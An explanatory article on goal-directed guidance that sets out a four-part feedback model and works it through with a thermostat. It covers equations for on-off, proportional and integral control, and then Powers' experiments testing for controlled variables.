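# Guidance by a represented goal: the four-part model and the thermostat

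## What it means for a system to be guided by a goal

In the philosophy of action and mind, guidance is control that steers a process towards a goal while the process is under way and corrects it when it strays. The standard example is a heating system with a thermostat. If someone sets the thermostat to 20 °C, the boiler comes on when the room is colder than that and goes off when the room is warm enough. Although the mechanism isn't mysterious, people naturally describe it in terms of purpose, saying that the boiler came on in order to warm the room.

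Taken at face value, that explanation is odd because it explains the boiler's firing now by a warm room that does not exist yet. The remark that bees huddle together to keep warm is odd in the same way. Tugby's *Teleology*, a 2024 book on ends and functions in nature, describes the traditional complaint that if a future outcome explains a present event, the outcome must cause that event backward in time, and few philosophers think this ever happens.

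Tugby replies that such explanations can be true even when the outcome never arrives. A knife has the function of cutting even if it is never used. Similarly, suppose someone leaves a window open on a freezing night, and the boiler runs until morning without getting the room anywhere near 20 °C. The boiler still ran in order to bring the room to 20 °C. But the room never reached that temperature that night, so its being at 20 °C could not have caused anything, whether earlier or later.

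Every cause in the thermostat's operation comes before its effect. Someone turned the dial in the evening. Later the sensor registered a temperature below the setting, the mismatch closed a switch, and the boiler fired. In an ordinary house the room would then have warmed until a reading matched the setting and the switch opened. The future temperature is involved only as what the setting specifies, and the setting is a present state of the thermostat. Gary Cziko's *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter on control theory and behaviour, likewise argues that purposeful behaviour in organisms and machines needs a goal state that the system already has, a comparison with current conditions, and action on the difference. It does not need "some future state having present effects".

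We need both the dial setting and the sensor to explain why the boiler stopped. The setting explains why it stopped at 20 °C rather than 25 °C, but without the sensor we could not explain why it stopped when it did.

### The four parts

The account divides into four parts.

1. A represented goal: an internal state that specifies the condition to reach or keep. In the heating system this is the thermostat's setting. Without it a temperature reading is only a reading, and nothing makes it too low or too high.
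2. Status feedback: information about the system's present condition, which the system's own earlier output has affected. The thermostat's sensor registers the temperature of a room that the boiler has already been heating. Without it, control is open-loop, meaning that it makes no use of information about its own results; a heater on a timer runs from six to eight whether the room is freezing or stifling.
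3. Corrective output: what the system does, in dependence on the difference between goal and status. The boiler fires when the reading falls below the setting and stops when the reading reaches it. Without that dependence there could be a thermometer on the wall, a note of the desired temperature beside it, and a boiler that ran regardless of both.
4. Gap reduction over time: the output tends to shrink the difference between the present condition and the goal. The boiler's heat moves a cold room towards 20 °C. A thermostat wired backwards, so that it fired the boiler in a warm room and cut it off in a cold one, would have the other three parts and would drive the room away from its setting.

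The word "tends" allows for the open window. The boiler could not keep up with the cold, but the same output closes the gap on most nights, and the system is still guided by its goal even when conditions keep it from reaching that goal. Marken's *The Study of Living Control Systems* defines control as acting to achieve goal results despite disturbances that would otherwise prevent them.

Cziko's chapter follows the diagrams in Norbert Wiener's book *Cybernetics* and names three essential components: a sensor, a comparator and an effector. In a car's cruise control, the sensor is the speedometer, the comparator works out how far the measured speed is from the desired one, and the effector is the throttle. The desired speed is a signal that goes into the comparator. These three components are hardware, whereas the four parts are conditions on how the hardware behaves, and a system can have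 the hardware without meeting the conditions. The backwards thermostat has all three components but corrects in the wrong direction. The four-part model is one convenient way to divide an account that others have divided differently, and its main advantage is that it lists the direction of the correction as a separate condition.

### From negative feedback to a represented goal

The feedback in this account entered the theory of purpose before the represented goal did. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to make purpose respectable again as a scientific concept. Their essay came out of wartime work in which, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The device was not a success, but the work led Wiener to think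 of purposeful behaviour as negative feedback, in systems that act to minimise the gap between their current state and a goal.

The essay acknowledges that its definition of purposeful behaviour is loose. Behaviour is purposeful if it can be interpreted as aimed at an end state in which the object stands in a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. The examples are clearer. A clock is designed for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement does not head towards a final condition. A gun may serve a definite purpose, but a person can also fire it at random, so the goal is not intrinsic to the gun's performance. The goal is intrinsic to a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, because reaching the target is part of how the torpedo itself operates.

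Negative feedback sets the torpedo apart. Rosenblueth and colleagues noted that engineers used "feed-back" in two senses. In an electrical amplifier, some of the output returns as input and adds to the signal without correcting anything. In the narrower, negative sense, the "margin of error" between the object and its goal controls what the object does, and signals from the goal restrain outputs that would otherwise overshoot. They reserved "teleological" for behaviour of this second kind. They thought teleology had fallen into discredit chiefly because people had defined it to imply a cause later than its effect. Without that implication, a teleological system can be as deterministic as any other.

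The essay by Rosenblueth and colleagues is unclear about how much feedback purpose requires. They wrote that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", but then described purposeful behaviour that has none while it is happening. Their example is a snake that strikes at a frog so fast that no signal from the frog could alter the strike. Perhaps the two claims are compatible because the snake uses signals from the frog before it strikes. Guidance also requires signals during the movement.

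They also saw that feedback can make things worse. A machine that follows a moving light may overshoot, receive an even stronger signal to turn back, and overshoot further the other way, so that its swings keep growing and it misses the light. They compared this with patients who have disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. In both cases there is a goal, plenty of feedback, and output that depends on the difference between the current state and the goal, yet that difference grows.

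The essay's larger weakness is that it places goals in the surroundings. It treats behaviour as a relation between input and output and deliberately leaves out the object's internal organisation, so its goals are things that emit signals, such as a ship or a light. This suits a torpedo but fits a heating system badly, because a room at 20 °C that does not exist yet cannot send a signal to the thermostat, and something inside the thermostat has to stand in for it. Wimsatt observed in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’* that critics of the essay, among them Taylor and Scheffler, attacked these "black box" assumptions.

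Control engineering already had the missing piece, the signal that sets the value for the comparator to hold. In 1973 the engineer William T. Powers published a book applying control theory to animals and people, in which that signal comes from within the organism. The philosopher Fred Adams was meanwhile working out a feedback model of goal-directed behaviour in general. *The Role of Intention in Intentional Action* (Adams and Mele 1989) traces the model's development. Adams introduced it briefly in a 1979 paper on functions and defended it in his 1982 doctoral dissertation, *Goal-Directed Systems*. In 1986 he applied it to intentional action in one article and answered standard criticisms of feedback models in another. Adams and Mele thought that earlier philosophers had abandoned such models too soon, in disputes over intentionality, the capacity of a state to be about something.

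Adams put the goal inside the system, and his conditions for intentional action show how. He lists three. According to Adams (1989), in *Tertiary Waywardness Tamed*, a person intentionally does A exactly when:

- the person has an intention to do A;
- an information feedback loop controls and monitors the person's bodily movements, so that the movements, as output, provide new information as input, which the loop compares with the intention and from which "error-corrections flow";
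- the bodily movements that result in A causally depend on that feedback process.

The intention here corresponds to the represented goal in the four-part model. The condition about the loop covers both status feedback and corrective output. Gap reduction is not a separate numbered condition, but the mention of correcting errors implies it.

A case where causal dependence fails shows why it is required. A man intends to drop a precious vase, and the intention makes him so nervous that his hands shake and the vase falls. His intention caused the fall, but he would have dropped the vase even if he had changed his mind. Adams concludes that the man did not drop it intentionally, because the nervousness alone was enough to make the vase fall and the feedback played no part.

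Adams also describes how to break the loop, which amounts to removing one part of the model at a time. Immobilising someone's arm stops corrections from reaching the world. Blindfolding or anaesthetising the person removes feedback about the movement. The loop can also fail because it is running on false information, as Adams finds in an example of Mele's. A student named Fred is sure that the answer to an exam question is "bee", a word printed next to the letter *a*. By a slip of the pencil he circles *b*, which happens to be the right answer, and he later copies it on to the answer sheet. He processes his mistake as success, so he doesn't correct it, and he gets the question right by accident.

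These conditions concern people and their bodily movements. Applying them to a thermostat means replacing the intention in Adams's account with a dial setting, and the arm with a boiler. Adams and Mele plainly had this kind of step in mind, since they described a unified model of goal-directed behaviour, modified for different types of system, as a long-range ambition. The substitution is also where the account is most open to attack, because a dial setting is much less clearly about something than an intention is.

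### Goals, functions and effects

Besides warming the room, a heating system raises the gas bill and makes the pipes tick. These are mere effects, since nothing in the system compares the gas bill with a desired bill and adjusts the boiler to match. Cziko's chapter makes the same distinction for cruise control. The system holds the car's speed steady, so one can predict how long a journey will take, but not how much fuel it will use, because fuel use has to vary with the hills and the wind.

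Functions are harder to distinguish from goals. Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, uses "goal" for an objective that an agent represents and that regulates its conduct, and "function" for an effect that feeds back on a behaviour and reinforces or selects it, whether or not anyone has the effect in mind. Samir Okasha's *Goal attributions in biology* draws a similar distinction between two ways of talking about animals. Biologists may treat a trait as a means to survival and reproduction, but in the study of animal minds, "goal-directed" behaviour is behaviour that results from a mental representation of a goal state. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, sets out a different view, on which an item has a function because it contributes to some goal of a system, as shivering helps to keep the body at 37 °C. On that view, the metal strip that bends with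 temperature in an old thermostat has the function of gauging temperature because doing so helps to keep the room at its setting. The strip has no goal of its own on either view, and listing the functions of a system's parts does not show that the system is guided.

The goal that matters for guidance is the one the system's own workings pursue, which may differ from what its designer wanted. Tugby cites a 1950 remark by Rosenblueth and Wiener that a weapon might turn out to be organised to kill innocent victims, contrary to its designer's intentions.

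### The order of judgement

To decide whether a system fits the model, it is best to start with its behaviour and ask what state it pursues, because without a candidate it is hard to know what to look for inside. The next question is whether anything in the system represents that state. A marble released anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom, but nothing in the marble represents the bottom. One can then ask whether the system receives information about its present condition, and whether that information changes its output in the right direction.

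A system that passes on all these points is guided, but the guidance may come from a process within the system rather than from the system itself. When the light fades and a person's pupils widen, some process in the body is at work, but the person is not doing anything. Harry Frankfurt made this difference central to the theory of action in a 1978 essay, which Aguilar (2020) re-examines in *The Standard Story of Action and the Problem of Agential Guidance*. The last question is whether the system is an agent at all. Good results on the earlier questions cannot settle this, since thermostats do well on feedback and hardly anyone would call a thermostat an agent.

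## The thermostat worked through with numbers

### One strip of metal, several roles

A boiler can only fire or not fire, so nobody can set it to 20 °C directly. A separate mechanism has to compare the air temperature with the set point and switch the boiler on or off. WPILib's *Control System Basics*, a guide for people who build competition robots, makes the same point about air conditioners. In many houses the mechanism is a strip of two metals. Jean-Simon Bonnemain patented a temperature controller with a bimetallic rod in 1783 and, as *Historical introduction* recounts, used it for hot-water central heating.

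Brass and steel make a suitable pair. For each degree of warming, 10 cm of brass lengthens by nearly two thousandths of a millimetre, and the same length of steel by just over one thousandth. Because the layers are bonded and can't slide past each other, the strip curls, and its free end moves much further than either layer stretches. In the usual thermostat, according to UCSB's *Bimetallic strip*, the strip forms a spiral. One end is attached to the dial, and the other sits near an electrical contact or carries a mercury switch that tilts with it. As the room cools, the free end moves towards the contact until it touches it and completes the circuit to the furnace. As the room warms, the strip pulls away again. Turning the dial up moves the attached end, so the room must get warmer before the strip pulls away.

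The thermostat's represented goal is the position of the strip's attached end, though whether such a position counts as a representation is a separate question. The curl of the strip gives the status feedback. The comparison is the distance between the free end and the contact, which depends on both the dial and the temperature, so no separate component does the subtraction. Corrective output starts with the current through the contact and ends with heat from the boiler. Gap reduction depends on the boiler warming the same air that warms the strip, so it isn't located in any part of the thermostat.

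The four parts are roles, and one piece of metal can fill several of them. The thermal switch in an electric kettle goes further in this than the wall thermostat. Its bimetallic disc flips inside out at one temperature, cutting off the current, and flips back at a somewhat lower one. The switch has no dial, and the disc's shape fixes both temperatures. Other devices divide the roles differently. Penn State's *Bimetallic Thermostat Controls* describes a pneumatic thermostat with a knob, a cam, a spring, a bimetal and a diaphragm, whose output is air pressure that moves dampers and valves. James Watt's governor for steam engines combined sensing, control and actuation in one mechanism, as lecture notes from the University of Illinois point out. Wiener explains in *Cybernetics* that two balls on rods swung outward as the shaft sped up, and a linkage from them closed the intake valves.

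Changing one thing and seeing what else changes is therefore a better way to find the four parts than opening the case and counting components. Turning the dial shifts the temperature at which the boiler cuts out. Warming the strip with a hand makes the boiler cut out early, even though the room is no warmer.

### The room as an equation

Let T be the room temperature, T_out the temperature outside, and u the state of the heater, 1 for on and 0 for off. The room then obeys

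dT/dt = −0.1(T − T_out) + 3u

in °C per hour. The first term is the heat loss: each hour the room loses a tenth of its excess over the outside air. The second term is the heater, which adds 3 °C per hour. When it is 20 °C inside and 5 °C outside, the loss is 1.5 °C per hour, so the room warms at 1.5 °C per hour with the heater on and cools at the same rate with it off. A heater that never stopped would bring the room to 30 °C above the outside air, where the loss would equal the heating.

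Engineers use this equation to model houses. Kundu, Sinitsyn and colleagues (2011) write it for air conditioners in *Modeling and control of thermostatically controlled loads*, so their version has the opposite sign on the heater term. The equation treats the room as having a single temperature, which is enough for what follows. *Power-Duration Characterization of Aggregated Thermostatically Controlled Loads via Reach and Hold Sets* (2024) uses two, one for the air and one for the solid mass of the building, because the air responds faster than the walls.

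The set point is 20 °C. The heater comes on when the room temperature falls below 19.5 °C and goes off when it rises above 20.5 °C. Between those limits, the heater stays as it is. *A Phase Model Approach for Thermostatically Controlled Load Demand Response* (2018) includes this condition explicitly in its switching rule. At exactly 20 °C, therefore, the heater may be on or off, depending on which limit the room crossed last. The separation between the two limits is called hysteresis. It stops small fluctuations in the reading from switching the heater rapidly on and off, as the University of Exeter's *Types of Feedback Control* explains.

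While the heater stays in one state, the room heads for a limiting temperature L, and the time it takes to get from T₁ to T₂ is

t = 10 ln[(L − T₁) / (L − T₂)] hours.

With 5 °C outside, L is 35 °C when the heater is on and 5 °C when it is off. A room that starts at 12 °C reaches 20.5 °C after 10 ln(23/14.5), or about 4.6 hours. The heater then turns off, and the room cools to 19.5 °C in 40 minutes. The heater turns back on and warms the room to 20.5 °C in another 40 minutes. The two times are equal because 20 °C happens to be halfway between 5 °C and 35 °C.

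If the outside temperature drops to −5 °C, the limits become 25 °C and −5 °C. The band stays the same, but the room now takes about 24 minutes to cool through it and about 120 minutes to warm through it. Published figures for real equipment have the same form. *Safe control of thermostatically controlled loads with installed timers*, a 2013 paper, describes an air conditioner that holds a room between 19.25 °C and 20.75 °C on a 32 °C day, with 20 minutes of cooling followed by 27 minutes of warming.

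These cycles also show why gap reduction has to be judged over time. During 40 minutes of heating, the gap between the room's temperature and 20 °C shrinks from half a degree to zero, then widens to half a degree again as the heater warms the room past 20 °C. The gap is widening for about half of every cycle. Someone who watched for only ten minutes could easily conclude that the heater was driving the room away from its setting.

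### The same heater on a timer

If a timer runs the heater for 40 minutes in every 80 instead, and it is 5 °C outside, the room settles into the same cycle between 19.5 °C and 20.5 °C, so nobody could tell the timer from the thermostat by watching the room.

When the temperature outside drops to −5 °C, the timer still supplies an average of 1.5 °C of heating per hour, which balances the loss only when the room is 15 °C warmer than the air outside. The average room temperature therefore falls from 20 to 10 °C, mostly within about a day. With the thermostat, the heater runs for 83 per cent of the time instead of half, and the room stays in its band. The thermostat does not measure the outside temperature. The heater runs for more of the time because the room cools faster and warms more slowly between the same two limits.

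A timer with an outdoor thermometer could hold the room at an average of 20 °C in any weather by running the heater for a fraction (20 − T_out)/30 of the time. This would still be open-loop control, because the timer would receive no information about the room. If a draught raises the rate of heat loss from 0.1 to 0.15 while the outside temperature stays at 5 °C, the timer still runs the heater for half the time, and the average room temperature falls to 15 °C. The thermostat runs the heater for three quarters of the time and keeps the room in the band. Åström and Murray (2020) explain in *Feedback Systems* that reaching a target by calculation alone requires exact knowledge of how strongly the process responds, which engineers usually don't have.

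### Breaking the parts one at a time

The thermostat loses its goal if the end of the spiral attached to the dial comes loose. The strip still bends by the same amount for each degree, but no particular temperature closes the contact.

If the sensor sticks at 19 °C, feedback stops and the heater never goes off. With 5 °C outside, the room climbs towards 35 °C. If the sensor instead reads 3 °C low, the heater comes on at a true 22.5 °C and goes off at a true 23.5 °C, so the room stays near 23 °C. The error, meaning the difference between the set point and the reading, stays within half a degree, while the room is about three degrees above the set point. Stronger corrections would not help, because they would depend on the same false reading.

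From the outside, this system behaves exactly like an accurate one set to 23 °C. In a bimetal thermostat, a false reading and a new setting can even have the same physical cause. A knock that slightly bends the strip changes the temperature at which it meets the contact, and this counts as a false reading rather than a new setting only because of the numbers printed on the dial.

An accurate sensor can still be in the wrong place. Franklin, Powell and Emami-Naeini, in *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, report that one of them had new ovens fitted against the wall behind the house thermostat. When dinner is in the oven on a cold day, he freezes in his study unless someone resets the thermostat. They also tell a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a reading below 300 degrees. A supervisor found the batch dangerously hot and the worker holding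 the thermometer under a cold tap, which lowered the reading without cooling the batch. Everyone got out just before the explosion.

Reversed wiring changes only the direction of the correction, so the room moves away from 20 °C. When it is 5 °C outside, a room that starts at 21 °C warms towards 35 °C and reaches about 30 °C in ten hours, while a room that starts at 19 °C cools towards 5 °C.

The output can also be too weak. On a night of −15 °C, the heater stays on and the room stalls near 15 °C, because the heater can keep it only about 30 °C warmer than the air outside. The room can reach its upper limit of 20.5 °C only if the outside temperature is above −9.5 °C. This breaks a design rule given by Franklin and colleagues, that a furnace must produce more heat than the house loses on the worst day. Åström and Murray say that the feedback loop is broken once an actuator, the device that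 acts on the process, reaches its limit, because its output then stays at the maximum whatever the sensor reading. Here the loop is only partly broken, because the heater would still go off if milder weather let the room warm to 20.5 °C.

The weak heater and the reversed wiring may look alike on a temperature chart, since in both cases the room moves away from 20 °C. But the weak heater slows that drift. When the room is at 20 °C and it is −15 °C outside, the room loses 3.5 °C per hour and the heater adds back 3 °C. The gap grows by about half a degree in the first hour, but without the heater it would grow about seven times as fast. The weak heater therefore still satisfies the fourth part of the model, as the boiler did on the night with the open window. With the wiring reversed, the heater makes a hot room hotter and does not warm a cold one.

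The system is also limited because it can heat the room but not cool it. On a 28 °C day the heater goes off and stays off, and the room drifts up to 28 °C and stays warm until the temperature outside falls.

### Proportional and integral control

An on-off controller uses full power whether the room is one degree too cold or ten. If the boiler can run at part power, the controller can make its output proportional to the error instead:

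u = 0.5 × (20 − T), kept between 0 and 1.

The boiler now runs at full power when the room is two degrees or more below the setting, at half power when it is one degree below, and not at all at 20 °C. This stops the cycling but leaves the room permanently too cold. The room settles at about 19.06 °C when the outside temperature is 5 °C, and at about 18.44 °C when it is −5 °C.

To see why, imagine the room at exactly 20 °C. The error is zero, so the heater is off, and the room is losing 1.5 °C per hour. It has to cool. As it cools, the error and the heating grow together until the heating balances the loss:

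0.1(T − 5) = 3 × 0.5 × (20 − T), which gives T = 19.06.

At that temperature the error of 0.94 °C keeps the heater at 47 per cent of full power, just enough to replace the heat that the room is losing. With no error, the heater would be off. eCampusOntario's *Instrumentation and Control Systems* states that proportional control "stabilizes an error; it does not remove it". In colder weather the room needs more heat, and under this rule the heater supplies more only if the error is larger.

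The number 0.5 is the controller's gain, the amount of output per degree of error. For a gain K, as long as the heater is within its range, the leftover error is

(20 − T_out) / (1 + 30K).

A gain of 5 would cut it from 0.94 °C to 0.1 °C. Franklin and colleagues work through a similar case with a car's cruise control. With a fixed throttle, a 1 per cent slope slows the car by 5 mph. With strong proportional feedback, the slope slows it by about 0.05 mph, but the car runs about 0.6 mph below the desired 65 mph even on level ground.

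The occupant could make up for the shortfall by turning up the dial. A setting of 21 °C holds the room at 20 °C when it is 5 °C outside, but when the outside temperature falls to −5 °C, the room drops to about 19.4 °C and someone has to turn the dial again. According to Åström and Murray, operators of early industrial controllers made this kind of adjustment by hand.

Integral control automates it. The controller keeps a running total of the error over time and adds a share of that total to its output:

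u = 0.5 × error + 0.2 × (total of past error, in degree-hours).

Suppose the room is at 19.06 °C when this second term comes into play. If it stayed there for an hour, the total would grow by 0.94 degree-hours and the heater's output would rise by almost a fifth of full power, so the room can't stay at that temperature. The total grows whenever the room is below 20 °C and shrinks whenever it is above, so the temperature can settle only at 20 °C, where the error is zero. With 5 °C outside, the total is then 2.5 degree-hours, which alone keeps the heater at half power.

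Åström and Murray prove this for integral control generally. If the output and the error both settle to constant values, the error must settle to zero, since otherwise the total would grow without limit. The proof assumes that the system settles, which integral action can make harder. *PI control* shows that integral action alone is slow and prone to oscillation on a process of this kind. Without the proportional term, and as long as the heater stayed within its range, this room's temperature would swing above and below 20 °C about every eight hours, with each swing about two thirds the size of the one before. With both terms at the values above, the temperature settles without swinging.

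Here is where the room ends up, in °C, under each way of running the heater (the timer's figures are averages):

| Control | 5 °C outside | −5 °C outside | −15 °C outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer, on half the time | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| On-off thermostat | 19.5 to 20.5 | 19.5 to 20.5 | 15 |
| Proportional | 19.06 | 18.44 | 15 |
| Proportional plus integral | 20 | 20 | 15 |

All three feedback controllers give the same result on the coldest night, because none of them can get more heat from the heater than it can produce. Integral control is the worst of them once that night is over. While the room is stuck five degrees short, the integral term grows every hour by the equivalent of the heater's full power, so after eight hours it is eight times the heater's maximum output. If the outside temperature then jumped to 5 °C, the heater would stay at full power long after the room had passed 20 °C,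 and the room would reach about 27 °C before it had been too warm for long enough to bring the integral term back down. Engineers call this windup, and they usually prevent it by stopping the integral term from growing while the actuator is at its limit.

Even in ordinary weather, integral control removes an error only after it has occurred. If the outside temperature drops suddenly from 5 to −5 °C, the room cools to about 19.5 °C over the next hour and a quarter, and returns to within a tenth of a degree of 20 °C about five hours after the drop. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* gives a general reason for the dip. A thermostat on a water bath gets no information about a cold flask until the flask starts to cool the water. A regulator that works from its own errors therefore can't be perfect, because holding the temperature constant would cut off the information it runs on. In Ashby's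 account, the small errors are useful because they make it possible to prevent large ones.

### Delay and overshoot

Now suppose that each sensor reading is 15 minutes old. On a 5 °C day, the on-off thermostat switches the heater off 15 minutes after the room passes 20.5 °C, by which time the room has reached nearly 20.9 °C. It also switches the heater on late, so the room falls to about 19.1 °C before it starts to warm. The swing grows from 1 °C to 1.7 °C, although the thermostat's limits haven't changed. When it is −5 °C outside, the swing becomes lopsided, from about 18.9 to 20.6 °C, because the room cools much faster than it warms.

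Stored heat has a similar effect. In the University of Exeter's model of a domestic oven, the temperature swings well beyond the switching limits because the heating element stores a lot of heat and keeps warming the oven after the current stops. NetLogo's *Thermostat*, a teaching simulation, has a delay between the heater and the thermometer, and its notes suggest switching the heater before the room reaches the desired temperature.

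Some bimetal thermostats do this with a short wire called an anticipator. It sits beneath the strip and warms it gently while the furnace is running, so the contact opens a little early, as UCSB explains. The anticipator makes the sensor read too high, which keeps the room closer to its setting than an accurate reading would. In the room with the 15-minute delay, adding 0.37 °C to the reading would stop the heater just as the room reached 20.5 °C on a 5 °C day. On a −5 °C day the same addition would be too large, and the heater would stop at about 20.25 °C.

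Proportional control can cause growing oscillations as well as overshoot. In the delayed room, a gain of 0.5 is safe, but above about 2.1 any small disturbance starts a swing that grows until the heater alternates between its limits. Near that gain a full swing takes about an hour, so the 15-minute delay is a quarter of a swing. The reading is therefore at its lowest, and the heater at its strongest, just as the room passes 20 °C on the way up. The heater is responding correctly to a reading that is 15 minutes out of date. Wiener warned that a badly designed thermostat could send a house into violent oscillations of this kind.

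The delay also limits how much a higher gain can reduce the leftover error. At a gain of 2.1, with 5 °C outside, the room would still settle about 0.23 °C below its setting, and raising the gain any further would make the temperature swing up and down.

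## Testing whether behaviour is directed at a goal state

An observer can read a thermostat's target temperature from its dial, but has to infer from behaviour what state, if any, a woodpecker or a bacterium is pursuing. Settling into a state is weak evidence of pursuing it, because almost every system settles into some state. A more useful test is to interfere with the system and see whether it compensates.

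### Persistence and plasticity

Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) offered a single account of goal-directedness for people, machines, and organisms that have no intentions. Sommerhoff later illustrated the idea with a chicken pecking at a grain and an imitation chicken that pecks regardless of where the grain is. If the imitation happens to hit the grain, the two pecks look the same, but when someone moves the grain, only the real chicken's peck follows it. Sommerhoff called this "directive correlation", meaning that the chicken's peck would have matched the grain's position over a range of places where the grain might have been.

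The philosopher Ernest Nagel described this pattern with two terms that later writers adopted, plasticity and persistence. As Bedau explains in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, behaviour is plastic with respect to a state if the system can reach that state by different routes or from different starting points. It is persistent if the system adjusts, within limits, to disturbances that could keep it from that state. Nagel's example is the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. After the animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and the muscles change how fast they release water into it. This behaviour is plastic because the blood returns to 90 per cent from above and below, and persistent because it does so despite the drinking and sweating.

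Both terms apply only relative to an outcome. A falcon's flight is persistent with respect to catching a vole but not with respect to keeping a straight course, since the falcon turns whenever the vole does. An observer therefore has to pick a candidate outcome before looking for either property. Tugby defines a disturbance as something that would prevent the outcome if the system did not compensate, so recognising one also requires knowing what would have happened without the compensation.

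### The test for the controlled variable

William Powers turned that comparison into a procedure, the test for the controlled variable. It has five steps:

1. Guess a variable that the system may be holding at some value.
2. Disturb it, by applying an influence that would change the variable if nothing opposed it.
3. Predict how far the variable would move without any correction.
4. Compare the prediction with what happens. If the variable moves as far as predicted, the system is not controlling it. If it moves much less, the system may be.
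5. Revise the guess and repeat. When a variable holds up against every disturbance, check that the system senses it, by blocking the sensing and seeing whether the variable starts to drift.

Suppose someone tries this on a heated house without knowing where the thermostat is. They first guess that the system controls the temperature of the bedroom. When they open the bedroom window, the room cools about as much as it would if the heating ran at a fixed rate, so that guess fails. They next guess the hall. When they leave the front door ajar, the hall cools much less than predicted, because the boiler runs for longer. They then put a warm lamp under a small box on the hall wall, and the hall gets cold while the air around the box stays near 20 °C. The system is controlling the temperature at the box. The hall's temperature seemed to be controlled in the earlier trial only because it is usually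 the same as the temperature at the box.

Biologists also have to deal with variables that normally change together. Okasha's *Goal attributions in biology* discusses Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day. Wright said that their goal is to keep the light around them constant, and that experiments with artificial light can show this. The goal is different from the behaviour's benefit, which Wright thought was a steady supply of oxygen and Okasha thinks is more likely to be the avoidance of predators. In a lake, light varies together with oxygen and the risk from predators, so only an experiment that separates them can show which one the plankton respond to.

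### A tracking experiment

Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, reported six experiments in which the controlled variable was a cursor, a bar of light on a screen. A practised subject used a handle to move the cursor up and down against a grid of dots. A computer added a disturbance, a random number smoothed to change slowly, so the cursor's position at each moment was the sum of the handle's position and the disturbance. The subject could sense the disturbance only by watching the cursor. A run lasted about a minute.

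In the simplest experiment, Powers asked subjects to keep the cursor level with the middle row of dots. They kept it there to within about 2 per cent of the full scale. They moved the handle up and down a great deal, and its curve was a mirror image of the disturbance. The correlation between handle and disturbance was normally above .99 in size, and Powers could often reach .998. The cursor's correlation with either was normally below .1.

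The mirror image follows from the arithmetic of the display. If c is the cursor's distance from the middle row, h the handle's contribution and d the disturbance, then

c = h + d.

Whenever c stays close to zero, h has to be close to −d. It makes no difference how the subject achieves this.

The cursor's low correlation with the disturbance is harder to explain, because it would not occur if the handle's position were simply proportional to the error. Powers estimated that subjects' output was at least 30 times as large as the error that prompted it. If the response were proportional, with h = −30c, then c would equal d/31. The handle would cancel about 97 per cent of the disturbance, and the cursor's movements would be an exact copy of the disturbance at about 3 per cent of its size, so the two would correlate perfectly.

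The data suggested something closer to integral control, in which the handle keeps moving as long as the cursor is off the middle row, and moves faster the farther off it is. The cursor's distance from the row then correlates with the handle's speed but only weakly with its position, since a handle that is high up may be rising, falling or standing still. Unsteadiness in the subject's hand would further weaken the correlation with position.

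This pattern can badly mislead an experimenter who infers the causes of behaviour from correlations. The disturbance accounts for almost all of the handle's movement, yet it can reach the subject only through the cursor, which correlates with almost nothing. Powers pointed out that an experimenter using a standard analysis would discard the cursor as irrelevant. *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* (Yin, 2013) makes the same point about a thermostat. The room temperature, the only thing the thermostat senses, stays almost flat while the fuel bill varies with the weather outside. Yin's other example is a person holding an umbrella upright in gusty wind. Arm muscle activity correlates closely with the wind, as if the nervous system were converting wind into muscle contraction, but the correlation disappears as soon as the person stops caring where the umbrella points.

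Powers put a nonlinear link between the handle and the cursor. The curve relating the subject's hand movements to the disturbance changed to match the new link, but the cursor stayed within about 2 per cent, as before, and most subjects noticed nothing. The curve's shape therefore depended on the apparatus, and an experimenter would have been wrong to treat it as a law of human behaviour.

### Which variable, and at what value

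The other experiments bear more directly on finding an unknown goal. In one, Powers asked subjects to hold the cursor steady at a position they chose, and they did so just as accurately. The subjects therefore set the value of the goal themselves. *Nature of Control*, an online version of the task, shows why this matters for scoring. A person who keeps the cursor about 100 pixels from the target gets a large error score, which suggests poor control, but also a high stability score, which shows that control is good. The person is pursuing a different goal from the one the scorer had in mind.

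A goal can also be a pattern. When Powers asked subjects to move the cursor in a slow rhythm, the handle at first moved in the same rhythm, and an observer would have thought the rhythm was in the arm movements. Once the disturbance began, the handle's movements became irregular while the cursor kept its rhythm.

The hardest display had four cursors side by side, each with its own random disturbance. The handle moved all four, two in one direction and two in the other. The subject picked one to hold still. To predict how much a cursor would move without correction, Powers treated the handle and the disturbance as unrelated, so that their variances add. If each would typically move a cursor by 10 millimetres, the two together should move it by about 14. Powers expressed the gap between the predicted and observed variation as a score, which is zero for an uncontrolled variable and negative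 for a stabilised one. Controlled cursors typically scored between −4 and −9. The others scored between −1 and 1 in short runs, and close to zero in runs of ten minutes. When Powers covered the controlled cursor with a strip of cardboard, the subject lost control of it, but covering the other three had no effect.

Subjects could also control relations between cursors, such as keeping two level with each other while both wandered, or keeping three in a straight line. Powers counted at least 16 features of the display that a subject could hold constant, though only one at a time, since there was only one handle. The handle always affected all of them, so nobody could have told from the hand movements alone which one the subject was controlling.

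The same reasoning applies to animals. In a common experiment, a rat gets one pellet of food each time it presses a lever a fixed number of times. Suppose the rat controls its food supply to keep it at two pellets a minute. It should press 20 times a minute if each pellet takes ten presses, and 40 times if each takes twenty. If the experimenter adds one free pellet a minute, a rat on the ten-press schedule should slow to 10 presses a minute, and with two free pellets it should stop. Powers reported that known results fit this pattern, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that food simply strengthens whatever behaviour comes before it. However, the prediction assumes near-perfect control, and Powers acknowledged that extreme schedules demand so much effort that the effort becomes a disturbance.

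### The marble and the pendulum

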